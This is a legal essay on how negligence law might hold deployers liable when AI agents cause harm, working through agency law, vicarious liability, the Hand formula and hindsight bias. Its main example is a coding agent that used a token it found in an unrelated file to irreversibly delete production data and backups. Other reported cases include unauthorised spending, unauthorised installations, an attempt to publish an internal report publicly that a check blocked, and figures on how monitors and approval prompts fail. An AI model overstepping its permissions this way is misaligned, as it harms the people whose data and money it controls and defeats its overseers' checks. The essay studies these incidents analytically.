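In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, in Civil Code section 1714.46 (enacted by AB 316), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers deployers as well as developers.

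The legislature acted before any real problem had arisen. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no examples of a defendant using this defence successfully. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

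Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as barring any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The committee's description of the April 2025 version mentions only the ban. The final law also has a subsection that preserves a defendant's right to present evidence on those three subjects.

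That subsection lists evidence on foreseeability under "any other affirmative defense", although plaintiffs normally have to prove foreseeability. The law probably does not shift that burden to the defendant, since the committee understood the bill to still require plaintiffs to prove every element of their case.

A deployer in California therefore cannot argue that it is not responsible because the agent did it, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to take a token from an unrelated file. Both arguments rely on the agent having acted without instructions, and judges will have to explain the difference to juries. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may give a court an early opportunity to distinguish them.

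The same distinction should apply when a deployer uses its agent's confession. If PocketOS faced a claim in California, it could not use the agent's reply, "I violated every principle I was given", to shift the blame to the agent, but it could use the reply to show that it had given the agent principles to follow. The rental firms could then use those principles to show that PocketOS had foreseen the danger.

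## Whether the agent's knowledge or conduct is charged to the deployer

Under the tests of foreseeability, an agent's understanding counts against its deployer only if it supports an inference about what people could have foreseen. Two rules that apply to employers would make that inference unnecessary. A court can treat an employer as knowing what an employee knows, and it can hold an employer liable for an employee's carelessness. If either rule covered AI agents, the rental firms could rely on what the PocketOS agent knew or did, however careful Crane and his colleagues had been.

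### How an employee's knowledge becomes the employer's

Imputation means treating one party's knowledge as another's. It is part of agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as employees, brokers and company officers. Lawyers call these people agents, but "representatives" is clearer when software is also involved. The person they act for is the principal. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of this field, imputes to the principal any fact that a representative knows or has reason to know, if it is material to the representative's duties.

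DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Bernard learns that Maisie holds an unrecorded lien on the land, tells nobody and completes the purchase. Isabella takes the land subject to the lien, as if she had known about it.

The rule exists because representatives sometimes have reasons to keep quiet. Bernard may lose his fee if the sale collapses, and Isabella may have hinted that she would rather not hear bad news. Imputation means that Maisie doesn't have to prove such a hint, which she could hardly ever do.

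This reasoning fits software badly. An AI agent has no fee to protect. A deployer might still try to avoid knowing about problems, for instance by switching off warnings that slow the work down, but courts already treat people who deliberately avoid learning something obvious as if they knew it. The claimant can use that rule against the deployer without relying on what the agent knew.

Section 5.03 also assumes that the representative is a person. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent, and that software cannot consent. The official commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. Desai and Riedl keep this definition and use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve,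 partly through the interfaces that control what an agent can ask other systems to do. At PocketOS, that interface was the weak point, since Railway's system accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation.

A principal can also be liable for using an ignorant representative. Suppose Isabella knows that her Vermeer is a forgery and lets Bernard, who believes it genuine, sell it as a Vermeer. Her knowledge does not pass to Bernard, but she is liable for misleading the buyer through him, just as if she had handed over a catalogue she knew to be wrong. A deployer that knows which files are off limits and never tells its agent is in a similar position, although its fault is carelessness, not fraud. Most of the forbidden actions in Yang and colleagues' experiments broke unstated rules like this. In such cases, the claimant relies on the deployer's knowledge, which the agent lacked.

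### Whose state of mind counted in *Quoine v B2C2*

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose knowledge matters when programs deal with each other and no human is watching. Quoine ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies. B2C2 traded on it using software written by Mr Boonen, who had set it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if the platform listed too few orders to work from. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left too few orders on the list. Quoine's system then closed out other traders' positions and bought ether on their behalf at Boonen's price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

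Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because B2C2 had known, or should have known, that the buyers were mistaken about the price. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the software and the moment of the contract. They asked whether he had written it when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept that price, and had meant to take advantage of the mistake. They concluded that he had not, and that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

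The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine offered this as proof that he recognised the mistake. The majority replied that the email showed, at most, what he thought once he had seen the trades, which was too late to count. Boonen was a human whose knowledge unquestionably mattered, yet even his prompt and accurate diagnosis could not show what he knew the night before. An agent's explanation of a deletion has the same defect, because it is also given after the event.

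Lord Mance, who also sat in *Baker*, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought of the trades on learning the circumstances, and he thought the answer was obvious. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords". He was deciding whether B2C2 could keep a windfall that it could still give back without loss, so what a trader would learn after the trades mattered. Later knowledge cannot affect whether a company should have let a command run, so the test does not help a claimant against a deployer on that point, however attractive it might be to replace the machine's missing state of mind with that of a well-informed person.

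The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge, quoted in Daley (2019), said such programs "do not know why they are doing something" and expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses that harder case. A coding agent can respond differently to the same input. Nobody at PocketOS, Anysphere or Anthropic decided that a login problem should lead to a deletion, so a court would find no programmer's reason for it.

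Another part of the judgment is easier to apply here. The majority said that if the person running a program learns of a problem after the program was written, and lets it keep running to profit from the problem, that later knowledge also counts. A negligence claimant would not have to prove the wish to profit, so anything the deployer has seen its agent do before the harm counts.

### Whether an unused ability is knowledge

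A court that treated software as a representative would still have to decide whether the agent knew, before it acted, what it could explain afterwards.

DeMott distinguishes having reason to know a fact from being someone who should have known it. Dora is selling a house for its owner. If she notices small piles of sawdust around the foundations and knows what they suggest, she has reason to know about the termites even if she looks no further. The owner is charged with that knowledge. If she never inspects the house, she may be someone who should have known, because inspecting was part of her job. She then has no knowledge to impute to the owner, but the owner may still be liable for entrusting her with a duty that she failed to perform.

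The PocketOS agent had access to its instructions, but it did not check what the volume contained.

However, Dora's case depends on someone who sees sawdust and understands termites putting the two together, and it is doubtful that language models do this. The models in Tang and colleagues' study usually took risks that they could identify in general terms. An ability that appears only when somebody asks the right question is more like a reference book in the office than a thought in an employee's head, and a company does not know something just because it owns a book that contains it. A court might say that a sensible company would have opened the book, but that is a criticism of the company's care, and the claimant has to prove it in the ordinary way.

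Courts differ on whether it matters where a representative learned something. American courts mostly disregard this, so if Bernard had heard about Maisie's lien at a dinner party, Isabella would still be charged with that knowledge. English courts give it more weight. In one case, a company secretary attending a relative's funeral heard the family's solicitor read out a document showing that someone had a claim over shares in the company. The court refused to treat the company as knowing about the claim, because the secretary was not there on company business.

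The American approach would produce strange results for AI, because a two-person business that rented a language model would be charged with knowing everything the model had learned that was material to the job. Under the English approach, the business would be charged with what the agent read while working for it, such as instructions, files and error messages, but not with what the model learned in training. If courts ever did impute an agent's knowledge to its deployer, the English approach would be more sensible.

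Even then, the imputed knowledge would come at the wrong time. PocketOS decided where to keep its token and its backups long before the agent ran into a login problem, so the agent knew nothing relevant that could be imputed then. Imputing its knowledge at the moment of the deletion would mean that PocketOS knowingly ran an unauthorised command against its own storage. That would be close to deliberate destruction, which nobody believes took place.

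### Paying for an employee's carelessness

A claimant who cannot charge the agent's knowledge to the deployer might be able to charge its conduct instead. Under vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes two limits. An employer is generally not vicariously liable for an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job. It is also not liable for an employee's "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes, though it remains liable during a minor "detour".

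Suppose PocketOS had employed a technician with the same instructions as the agent, and the technician found a token, guessed that a deletion would affect only test data, ran it, and then sent Crane the agent's reply. That reply comes close to admitting negligence. The rental firms would still have to overcome the rule on financial loss, but they would not have to show that PocketOS was careless with its tokens, backups or supervision. If courts extended an employer's liability for its employees' negligence to software, an agent that ignored a rule it could state would look careless in the same way, and the deployer would have to pay even if it was not at fault itself.

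But the firms could win without the reply. The standard of care is objective, so a technician who deleted the volume would be just as negligent even if they could never see why deleting it was wrong, like the farmer who trusted his own judgment about the haystack. The drug wholesalers Alder and Birch would both pay for their spoiled insulin, although only Alder's agent could explain the mistake. A correct explanation would help show that the information was available, but it would not be the reason for liability.

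Vicarious liability would not raise the deployer's standard of care either. A company that had issued a narrow token, stored its backups elsewhere and paid someone to approve deletions would still be liable if its agent carelessly got around all three safeguards. The doctrine may be a good way to decide who should bear the loss, but it does not support the claim that an agent's understanding requires more care from the company that uses it.

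Another technical obstacle is that an employer is vicariously liable for a wrong the employee has committed, and software cannot commit a wrong because it owes nobody a duty. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) is one of several works that would extend the employer's liability to deployers by analogy. A court that did so would need a way to decide when software has behaved badly.

### Proposals for judging what software does

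In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott proposed a negligence test for computers that have taken over a person's job and that their suppliers can show are safer than a reasonable person. Courts would ask whether the computer's act would have been negligent if a person had done it. If so, the supplier would be liable. Because the alternative was strict product liability, Abbott meant the test to lighten the supplier's burden and so encourage the use of safer machines. He also expected courts to one day judge people against the standard of a reasonable computer.

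To apply the idea to deployers, a court must choose whether to compare the agent with a reasonable human or a reasonable agent. A reasonable human technician would not have run the PocketOS command, but it is less clear what a reasonable agent would have done. If the court used the typical model in Li and colleagues' experiments as the standard, breaking rules might pass for normal behaviour. The human standard protects victims better, and juries already know how to apply it.

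Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address a different problem in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Some legal rules, including parts of defamation and copyright law, depend on what a person intended. If an AI program has no intentions, a company could escape these rules by having a program do the work. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by holding AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and making the people and organisations that design, deploy and use them responsible for meeting those standards. This approach does not depend on mental states, so it would be odd for a claimant relying on it to emphasise what the agent understood.

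Yao would look for the answer in the agent's log. To classify a harmful step, a court would ask four questions.

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act, without confirmation?

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor because Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the means. Yao therefore argues that Heyneman should not automatically be liable, and that liability should fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments unchecked.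 If an agent instead pursues a goal that nobody gave it, Yao calls this a "computational frolic". In that case, Yao would release the user entirely and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The PocketOS deletion resembles the Davos sponsorship. A chain of steps led from a routine task, through a login problem, to an irreversible act that nobody had confirmed. However, Yao's rule protects a user who merely set the goal but not a deployer who left the agent unconstrained, and PocketOS was both that user and that deployer.

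The comparisons are also much harder to justify when the worker is software. A victim can sue a careless contractor, who may well be insured, but cannot sue the software. An employee on a frolic is pursuing private business, whereas an agent that deletes a volume to clear a login error is still doing the deployer's job, even if it does it badly. In California, a deployer who argued that its agent was on a frolic would also come close to raising the defence that AB 316 prohibits.

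Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is more useful because, despite its name, it applies to developers. They would have to build in confirmation before high-risk actions, clear signs of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court would examine whether developers had included these safeguards and would not have to decide whether a machine had behaved reasonably.

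### What the tribunal did in *Moffatt v Air Canada*

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while looking for a flight. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could book first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare later. The airline did not allow this and refused the refund. Air Canada later admitted, according to Business Law Today, that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the page on bereavement travel.

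Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives including a chatbot". This was a peculiar argument, since employers are regularly liable for what their servants say. The tribunal said that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, without taking up the comparison with employees. Low (2024) reproduces the passage in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for private lawyers.

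The tribunal then found that the airline itself had been careless because it "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not impute any knowledge to the airline or treat the chatbot as a careless employee.

However, those passages do not identify a test or review the airline should have carried out. In practice, the wrong answer was enough to establish carelessness. This is easier to defend for a statement about the airline's own policy, because the airline knew the policy and could have compared the chatbot's answers with it. A deployer has no comparable reference for every command a coding agent might run. The decision also carries limited weight. It comes from a tribunal for small disputes, and Steve Hedley, who raised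 it on the mailing list, thought its analysis rather superficial. Low agreed with the result, reasoning that a company may make statements through any technology it likes but should expect to be liable if they are false.

The correct policy was on the same website, one click away from the wrong advice. This did not excuse the airline, but the tribunal also did not hold it to a higher standard on the ground that its system could have produced the right answer.

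### The human choices behind the agent's conduct

DeBardeleben objects to treating the AI system as the wrongdoer, because "the deployer owns the deployment; the model is a component inside it". Some reports of the Hugging Face break-in said that OpenAI's models had gone rogue, but DeBardeleben points out that OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. A court that asked only whether the agent was careless could decide that case without hearing any of this, and could decide the PocketOS case without learning why a token with full powers was in an unrelated file.

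Mukherjee and Chang reply that their proposed legal fiction is "permeable", because a court would look through the agent to the people behind it. The court would examine the agent, map how developers, deployers and users had each contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among them. They cite Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund that the master provided. The master was fully liable for dealings he had ordered, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. His liability therefore depended on how much he chose to entrust to the slave, much as a deployer's might depend on how much access it gave the agent.

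This works as a defence of using the agent's behaviour as evidence. It also accepts most of DeBardeleben's point, because once the court is examining the people and their decisions, the court no longer needs to call the agent careless.

Supporters of vicarious liability can instead answer that an employer that must pay in any event has good reason to look for precautions itself, without a judge specifying which ones to take. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual means of controlling a representative (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on AI agents, which make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. But a deployer can narrow a token's permissions without interpreting the agent's decisions, so the threat of having to pay would still do some good. However, vicarious liability makes a careful company pay as much as a careless one for the same accident, and other companies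 cannot learn what to change from a judgment that "the agent was careless".

The human choices would probably matter again when the deployer tried to recover its loss. An employer that has paid for an employee's mistake can sometimes recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords once held a lorry driver liable to his employer on this basis, though DeMott notes that such claims are rare. A deployer could recover nothing from an AI agent, so it would turn to the companies that supplied the agent, the model and the storage. A court dividing the loss among them would have to ask who issued the token, who left out the confirmation step and who kept the backups on the same volume.

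## The cost of a check before the agent acts

A claimant who cannot attribute the agent's knowledge or conduct to the deployer has to show that the deployer itself failed to take a precaution it should have taken. According to the claimant's fourth and fifth premises, that precaution was a check before the agent acted, which would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. American lawyers often test such claims with a formula from a case about an unattended barge.

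### The Hand formula

The barge, the *Anna C*, was moored in New York Harbor in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. Its attendant, or bargee, went ashore at five one afternoon. At about two the next afternoon, while he was still away, two men from a tug carelessly adjusted the barge's mooring lines, and it broke loose with five other barges. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank. The companies responsible for the tug argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because nobody had been on board.

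In the federal appeals case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (2d Cir. 1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. All three vary with the circumstances. For example, a storm or a crowded harbor makes a breakaway more likely. The burden includes the bargee's confinement as well as wages, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court decided only that in a busy wartime harbor the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

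Taken literally, the formula compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected loss, although few precautions remove all of it. The marginal form compares the burden of one more precaution with the harm it would avert, given those already in place. If a check would lower the probability of a loss from P₁ to P₂, the deployer should add it when its burden, B, is less than (P₁ − P₂) × L. The claimant's fourth premise already takes this form.

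The court reasoned similarly when it divided the damages. The men from the tug would have ignored any protest from the bargee, so his absence did not cause the breakaway, and the owner recovered in full for the propeller damage. But a bargee on board would have found the leak, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

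The formula supports the fifth premise. It uses the factors that section 3 of the *Restatement* lists and that Lord Reid weighed without algebra, but it does not settle every case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute the formula as a definition of negligence, and predicts that developers will argue that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. The marginal form answers that argument by counting only the usefulness that the check would sacrifice, since a claimant who wants a check is not asking anyone to give up the agent.

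### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agent takes 10,000 risky actions a year, two of which would each cause a $200,000 loss, for an expected annual loss of $400,000. The deployer could have the agent review each action first, at $0.05 per action. The review would catch 60% of the harmful actions and wrongly stop 2% of the harmless ones, and each wrong stop would cost $10 in delay and staff time.

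- *Running the review* costs 10,000 × $0.05 = $500.
- *Wrong stops* cost about 200 × $10 = $2,000.
- *The harm averted* is 60% of $400,000, or $240,000.

The check costs about $2,500 and prevents losses of nearly a hundred times that amount. It would still pay for itself if each loss were only $2,100, so this deployer could hardly use cost to justify leaving it out.

Now suppose that the agent catches 5% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 30% of harmless ones, and that each harmful action would cause a $500 loss. The check would cost about $30,500 and avert $50. A sensible company would not run it, however well the agent explained its mistakes afterwards.

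The agent's ability to recognise a hazard affects these sums through the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. A deployer can estimate both rates from repeated trials, but not from one correct explanation after an accident.

Mukherjee and Chang would also take P and L from the system's own risk assessments, which they think could replace much speculation. This works best when the system logged a warning before the harm and its developer ignored it. They consider ignoring a warning worse than never having acquired the means of getting one. But few systems' estimates will be accurate enough to put straight into the formula, and a court would want to know how often similar warnings had come true.

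### What confirmation steps cost in practice

A deployer could instead have a person approve every action, but approval fatigue soon sets in, much like the alert fatigue Herbosch describes. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run individual commands. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

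In Anthropic's trial with planted commands, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. The automatic check's performance did not change over the session. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would, so a worried engineer would probably catch more.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A court should count these figures in the deployer's favour when a claimant argues that a human should have approved every action, because a precaution that staff will switch off prevents less harm than it seems to.

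In the invented example, suppose each approval takes a minute of an engineer's time, worth $1. Approving all 10,000 actions would cost $10,000, and an engineer who caught 5% of the harmful ones would prevent $20,000 of harm. Under the Hand formula, approval would be worth its cost if the deployer had no other protection. But the automatic check prevents twelve times as much harm for a quarter of the price. If the deployer already had that check, human approval would prevent only 5% of the remaining $160,000 of harm, or $8,000, which is less than its $10,000 cost.

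An automatic check can be very cheap. Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code subscribers for the one it provides. The check skips actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files, much as Hand would have let the bargee go ashore when there was little danger. According to Anthropic, wrongly stopping an action usually leads to just one retry, because the agent is told why the check refused and looks for another way. The program turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

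Some actions still justify the time a person spends reviewing them. Anthropic recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses the automatic check for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. A reasonable deployer might do the same and ask for approval rarely enough that the person answering still reads the request.

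### When other companies do not run a check

A deployer might reply that most of its competitors let their agents act unchecked. Judge Hand rejected a similar defence fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio forecasts would have warned the masters in time to take shelter, but the only radios on board were the masters' own, and neither worked.

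Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand still held the tugs liable because a reliable set was cheap and gave great protection. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find it inadequate.

Hand also had to decide whether a radio would have made a difference. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. The master of the *Hooper* said much the same, but Hand discounted his answer because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning". Hand was more impressed by other masters who had heard a milder forecast that day and had taken shelter. The nearest equivalent for a missing check is to rerun the agent with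 the check in place, without telling it the outcome.

Automatic checks on agents are spreading. Anthropic made its check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, four months after the PocketOS deletion. Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, and 80.2% rated safeguards that automatically block agents from breaking company policy as critical or highly critical. The researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the executives who gave those ratings may not have installed such safeguards. But the survey would make it harder for a deployer to say that nobody in the business saw the need for them.

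*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that where the legal standard is what is reasonably practicable or what a competent professional would do, a cost-efficient tool that outperforms people must be used. It cites the Australian companies Westpac and Crown, which regulators pursued for lacking adequate automated systems. Financial regulation specifically required such systems, but most deployers face no comparable rule. A claimant against them would have to rely on *The T.J. Hooper* and prove that the check was available, affordable and effective when the agent acted.

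### What the check adds to other safeguards

The calculations so far leave out any other protection for the data. Suppose the deployer in the invented example also gives the agent narrow permissions and keeps backups in a separate place, and these measures together prevent 95% of the harm. The expected loss falls from $400,000 to $20,000. If the agent's review still prevents 60% of the remaining loss, it saves $12,000. That is one-twentieth of what the review saved before, but still almost five times what it costs.

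By the same reasoning, a deployer cannot use the check as an excuse for neglecting the ordinary safeguards. Even with the check running, permissions and backups would avert 95% of the remaining $160,000, or $152,000.

The next table keeps the invented workload, losses and costs but varies the quality of the check. Two rows use rates that Anthropic and Yang and colleagues measured on quite different sets of actions, so those rows can't be used to rank the products.

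| Harmful actions caught and harmless ones stopped | Yearly cost of the check | Harm averted without other safeguards | Harm averted with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 2% (invented) | $2,500 | $240,000 | $12,000 |
| 83% and 0.4% (Claude Code, Anthropic) | $900 | $332,000 | $16,600 |
| 8% and 10% (Codex without the relevant rule, Yang and colleagues) | $10,500 | $32,000 | $1,600 |

Even the weakest check in the table is worth its cost when the agent could destroy everything, but it stops being worth it once the ordinary safeguards are in place. A deployer that has already protected its data can therefore defend leaving out a weak check, but will find it hard to defend leaving out a good one.

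The last column assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so that the review catches the same share of the harmful actions that get past the other safeguards as it does of harmful actions in general. But one mistake can easily make the review and the other safeguards fail together. An engineer might mislabel a live volume as a test volume, and so give the agent full access to it and leave it out of the backups. When the agent reviewed its plan to delete the volume, it would read the label and approve the deletion. If most of the remaining accidents were like this, the review might catch only 10% of them and avert $2,000 in losses, less than its cost of $2,500. It would have to catch 12.5% to break even.

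At those figures, the Hand formula would let a deployer leave out the check. Workplace safety law can be stricter. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that this law requires an available and suitable control unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A $2,500 check is not grossly disproportionate to a $2,000 risk. That test would matter if the agent controlled machinery near workers, but not for rental bookings.

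The check can also be worth more when the other safeguards fail together. Suppose that the permissions would stop 80% of the harm and the backups would recover three-quarters of the rest, for 95% protection in total. If the backups sit on the same volume as the live data, a command that gets past the permissions destroys both, and protection falls to 80%. The expected loss is then $80,000, of which a review that catches 60% averts $48,000. PocketOS had this weakness, and one command erased both its data and its newer backups. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work, a loss that a usable backup elsewhere would have prevented.

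A deployer can make the check more independent of the agent. Cuadros and Maiga explain that the oversight agent in the Cincinnati laboratory used a different model, had not seen the social media thread that preceded the installation, and inspected the system directly instead of reading the main agent's summaries. It found and removed one unauthorised package the next morning, too late to prevent the damage, and missed the other 107 components until a fuller review days later.

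### Whether ordinary safeguards already decide the case

A claimant needs to prove only one breach that caused the loss. In a case like PocketOS, the broad token or the badly placed backups may be enough. The claimant could prove either without mentioning what the agent understood, so the agent's explanation would add little.

Crane's view of the accident supports this objection. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Crane put more weight on the systems around the model than on the model's decisions.

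Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS deletion, announced that volumes deleted through its API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. The delay protects equally well against an agent, a faulty script and a careless employee. Abdelwahab makes the same point about the original command, which got the same response as any automated deployment job would have. PocketOS was not the first customer affected. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

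Cuadros and Maiga consider a similar objection to their account of the Cincinnati incident, that the agent's unrestricted access explains everything. They call this partly correct, but reply that access alone does not explain how the agent went about the installation. That matters to a researcher who wants to know why the agent behaved as it did, but a claimant can win without knowing why.

The objection therefore succeeds for PocketOS, and probably for most accidents in which an agent destroys data it never needed to touch. It is weaker when the agent needs the dangerous power to do its job. A purchasing agent must be able to pay, and a publicity agent must be able to publish. A spending limit would have stopped the sponsorship in Davos, but no permission setting can separate a wise payment of ordinary size from a foolish one. Yao describes agents that publish damaging posts without review,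 and notes that a single permission request at setup does little once an agent has been running for a long time. The remaining option is to review each important action as it comes up, and the value of that review depends on what the reviewer can recognise.

Backups also cannot undo some kinds of harm. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automatic check blocked the attempt. A backup cannot make a report secret again after strangers have read it, or help a patient who has taken spoiled insulin. If denying the agent the power to cause such harm would have been unreasonably costly, the lack of a check may be the only breach a claimant can allege.

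The check can also matter for part of a loss. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame": how an AI reported its mistake), describes a developer whose agent mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and backups restored only some of the data. The developer had given the agent unlimited rights, so the ordinary objection applies here too. But suppose a careful deployer had limited the agent's rights to what its job required and made a backup every night, and the agent wiped the database at five in the afternoon. The backup would save everything except that day's entries. A court could then treat the loss of those entries as the court in *Carroll Towing* treated the damage from the sinking, and hold the deployer responsible for it only if a check would probably have stopped the command.

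## Judging earlier care by what was said after the harm

Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely a loss looks beforehand, but a court has to decide this after the loss, perhaps with the agent's explanation in front of it. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains that the law requires judges and juries to base their view of breach on what the defendant knew or should have known before the injury, and to disregard the obvious fact that its precautions failed.

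The PocketOS agent's reply came too late for Crane to act on, so it can count against his company only as evidence of something that already existed, such as an ability the agent had or a danger people could have foreseen. Jurors may find it hard to consider the reply only for that purpose.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the 1975 experiments that provide the best-known evidence of hindsight bias in people. Students at two Israeli universities read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned nothing about the outcome. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

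Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that result 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no outcome. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

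The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkas won rated it at 4.11.

In a second experiment, students who knew the outcome had to answer as if they did not, and they overestimated what they would have known. In a third, they overestimated what other people had known. A juror has much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

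Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect on a question of legal care. Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, listened to a half-hour recording about an invented case. The city of Duluth had built a drawbridge over a river that usually froze in winter. Ice and debris caught under the bridge could dam the river and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator for the winter. The others heard it as a trial, held after the city had decided against an operator, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and the flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups had to decide whether a flood was probable enough, under a threshold based on the Hand formula, to justify the expense of an operator.

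According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of people asked in advance wanted the city to hire an operator, but 56.9% of those who heard the trial thought it should have hired one. Most jurors would therefore have called the city careless for a decision that three-quarters of the first group thought sensible.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, when they repeated the second experiment with 890 people. Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original had low replicability. The failures are a reason to doubt the exact figures for obscure wars. They are weaker evidence against the effect in court, because several later studies of negligence have also found that people who know of a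 bad outcome judge it more foreseeable and the defendant more careless.

Some of the change in people's estimates may be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines someone who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkas won. On hearing that the Gurkas won a fifth, that person should raise their estimate of the chance of a Gurka victory above 50%. A flood in a bridge's first winter is also some evidence that floods are more common than the city thought. But a juror who learns this from the flood has learned something the city could not have known when it decided against having an operator.

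### What a fluent admission could add

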